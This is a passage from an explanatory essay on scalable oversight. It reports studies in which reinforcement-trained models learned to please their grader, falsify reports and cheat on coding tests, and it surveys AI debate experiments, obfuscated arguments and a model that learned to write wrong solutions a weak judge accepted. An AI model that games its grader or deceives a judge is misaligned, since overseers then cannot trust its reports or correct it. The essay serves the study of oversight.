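More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on harmless questions of programming style, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. The increase in following the grader was clear in two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed in the other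 two.

To check the method, the researchers used it on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. A model trained to cheat on programming tests followed the grader's supposed preferences much more than the unmodified model did.

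These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they differ from the model OpenAI released. They were also graded mostly by programs that check code, not by people judging answers. The results are therefore indirect evidence about chatbots that discuss medicine or politics. But they show that a model can learn to do what its scoring process rewards, not only what its developers meant to reward.

This makes honesty harder to test. If a developer had tested only the late copy that was trained to expect a grader that rewards honesty, they would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.

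## Whether letting two persuaders argue favours the truth

A grader who cannot check an answer could let a second speaker attack it. In 2018, the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this with two equally capable AI systems. Each system tries to win by arguing for the opposite answer to the other's, before a judge who knows less than either of them. The proposal depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, a speaker who expects an able opponent does best to tell the truth.

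Debate favours the truth only if the judge can recognise a successful refutation, even one she could never have found herself. Plato's doctor and cook both address the jury of children, but the cook wins because the children can't tell that the doctor's reply is good.

### One quotation against another

Suppose two speakers have read a long report on a drug trial, and a judge who hasn't read it must decide whether the tablets prevented strokes. The first speaker says they didn't, and quotes the report: "After six months, both groups had suffered similar numbers of strokes." The second quotes the next sentence: "After five years, the tablet group had suffered 40% fewer." If software confirms that both quotations are genuine, the judge can see without medical knowledge that the second quotation rebuts the first speaker's argument.

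If only the first speaker had addressed her, his true quotation would have misled her. An opponent can supply what he left out.

An opponent also saves the judge work. Suppose a case contains 20 claims, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one. She has a 5% chance of finding the error if she picks at random, but will always find it if an opponent knows which claim is false and points to it.

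Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate to consulting a single adviser, whom they assign at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time.

### Stories the judge could not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with 19 people, most of them university debaters, who took turns debating questions about science fiction stories and judging the debates. Debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the software marked as genuine.

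Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser. The difference is only just statistically significant, and changes in who took part may explain some of it, because the single-adviser sessions began months after the debates. Debates also revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in single-adviser sessions.

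Advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, they had failed to get the key evidence from that adviser. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked evidence they could have used.

When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were about as accurate with a debate (78%) as with a single adviser (80%). GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

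*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with AI debaters on the same kind of story. For each argument, a language model wrote 16 versions, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a single adviser, and 60% with no help. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

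In further tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the speakers were. The judge gave more right answers when opposing debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when a single adviser was. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness helped the right answer more than the wrong one in debates, and did the reverse when an adviser spoke alone.

This may be the best evidence that competition can make persuasive skill help a judge find the truth, but the result depends heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

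### Judges who have the same information

Debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by giving judges information they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser across the tasks. Most judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had an article the judges couldn't see. On the other tasks, debate improved on answering alone only slightly or not at all, and it sometimes made the judges' answers worse.

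Debate can also outperform a single adviser more easily when that adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found this adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject right ones. Overall, they were no more accurate than with the adviser alone.

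Whether an opponent helps the judge therefore depends on how often the first speaker is wrong. Suppose an opponent makes the judge 5 percentage points less likely to accept a right answer and 25 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong one. The opponent then improves the judge's accuracy only if the first speaker is wrong more than one time in six.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and let the second speaker agree with the first. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic gave its own assessment of whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

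In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, treating its disagreement as one more opinion to report. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a judge who takes the critic's word without checking gains nothing unless the critic is right more often.

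### Claims about COVID-19 and unfamiliar technology

The stories were fictional, so judges had no opinions about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of them. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser, and cited sources the researchers had given it.

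Debates raised participants' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while conversations with a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61% to 60%. The adviser was more persuasive when it was right. It persuaded 75% of the participants who had started out wrong when it argued for the right answer, and 51% of those who had started out right when it argued for the wrong one. Accuracy still fell because more participants had started out right than wrong.

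Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views but rose by five points among sceptics, so debate's advantage among sceptics could be due to chance.

Debate also made participants' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates. After a single adviser they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

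*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of at most 100 words. The share of people choosing the right answer rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but went from 51% to 49% after hearing from a single adviser.

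The rise looks more impressive than it is. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would produce, so if everyone had simply guessed again, their accuracy would have risen by about nine points. The groups had only about 80 to 90 people each, and the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. By itself this is weak evidence for debate, but it agrees with the earlier experiments:

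| Experiment | Speakers | What the judge saw | Right after a debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Arguments and verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Arguments and verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | Arguments with cited sources | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | Short arguments | 58% | 49% |

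Adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy by about ten points each time. Accuracy was much higher where judges could rely on verified quotations, but the questions and participants also differed, so the quotations may not be the only reason.

Some of the ten points may come from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a comparison that would separate these effects, in which the judge reads two one-sided cases that don't respond to each other. None of the four experiments with human judges included this comparison. With AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

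### Arguments too long to check

In theory, debate can settle questions far too complicated for the judge to examine in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

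This narrowing can be very fast. If an argument has a million steps and the opponent can always say which half contains the error, 20 halvings lead to a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that, for any question debate can settle, the amount of the debate the judge must inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the question's size.

But the opponent has to be able to find the error. Suppose a speaker claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. A computer can quickly show that it isn't, without finding its factors. The speaker then divides his claim into two parts, that the number has no factors below some point and that it has none above that point. His opponent knows that at least one part is false, but to find out which, she might have to factor the number, which could take longer than anyone has.

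Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A liar can create it without knowing where his own error is, by repeatedly dividing a false claim into smaller, plausible ones until neither speaker can locate the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this happened in earlier tests without anyone planning it.

The judge can't solve the problem by checking a random sample of steps. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and she checks ten at random and finds them all correct. If exactly one step is false, she had a 90% chance of missing it, so her finding should raise her confidence that the argument is sound only from 50% to about 53%.

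One reply is to make the speakers write out the whole argument in terms the judge could follow, so that any objection has an answer somewhere in the text. An honest speaker can then always win without enormous computing power. But someone must produce all that text. In the programming example, the first system would have to explain how and why every part of its code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, which relieves the opponent of having to find the error:

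1. The first speaker, the prover, divides the claim into smaller claims.
2. The second, the estimator, only states how probable each of these is.
3. The prover picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach something the judge can check.

If neither speaker can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins. So a prover gains nothing by hiding an error so well that she can't find it herself, because she can't show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced. The paper proves that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average while using roughly as much computation as the prover does.

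Some honest arguments also lose under these rules. Suppose a proof has 100 independent steps, all correct, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. Each estimate is nearly right, but together they give the conclusion only a 37% chance of being true (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs what the paper calls a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays about as probable when the probabilities of its parts change a little. A case that rests on three separate trials, any one of which would be enough, is stable, but a long chain of deductions usually isn't.

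This is a mathematical result about idealised speakers. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability after three of the authors found an error in the main theorem.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has the two sides work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can verify. That should help when both sides are honestly uncertain, but a speaker who benefits from confusion has less reason to cooperate.

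### Errors that both sides share

An opponent who makes the same mistake as the first speaker won't expose it. Language models are prone to sharing mistakes because developers train them in similar ways on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

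*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a right answer that some model had given.

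The debate experiments avoid most of this problem because the researchers offered two answers, one of them right, and assigned a speaker to each. Outside an experiment, two models that believe the same falsehood may both fail to raise the right answer. Assigning one of them to argue for the right answer may not be enough either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, although its questions were matters of opinion. If the same is true of factual questions, the model defending the truth would be less convincing.

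Adding judges helps only if they differ from one another. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false background beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one only 9% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, which were also given varied personal backgrounds, the first rate fell to 11% and the second rose to 28%.

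### Judges swayed by length and style

Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of judges' mistakes after debates to superficial features of how a debater behaved, and 8% to rhetoric. These shares are small, but the rules limited the influence of style. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater at most 750 characters per turn, Khan and colleagues 150 words, and Carro and colleagues 100 words, so neither side could overwhelm the other with text. In the contests against champion debaters, the AI's advantage seemed to come from the length and speed of its messages, and such limits remove those advantages.

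In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The trained model's accuracy then reached 74.7% and held there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic.

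In early trials, however, the critic's messages grew much longer, and it soon won almost every exchange, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. But an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

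### Conversations without an opponent

In ordinary use, a chatbot has no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. Commercial chatbots are not told to defend the wrong answer half the time, as the advisers in these experiments were, so their users should do better than the judges did. But when a chatbot is wrong or one-sided, its users have to find the missing evidence themselves.

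A patient who gets advice about her blood pressure tablets from one chatbot could ask a second to criticise it. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one independent critique might be enough, provided the critic is better than she is at spotting mistakes and she checks what it points out. A model from another developer is a better choice than a second copy of the same model because it is less likely to share the first one's errors.

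She would gain most if the critic pointed her to something she could look up, such as a sentence in the leaflet that came with the tablets. If it only gave a contrary opinion, she would again be choosing between two confident speakers on a subject she doesn't know, as she was with the doctor and the neighbour.
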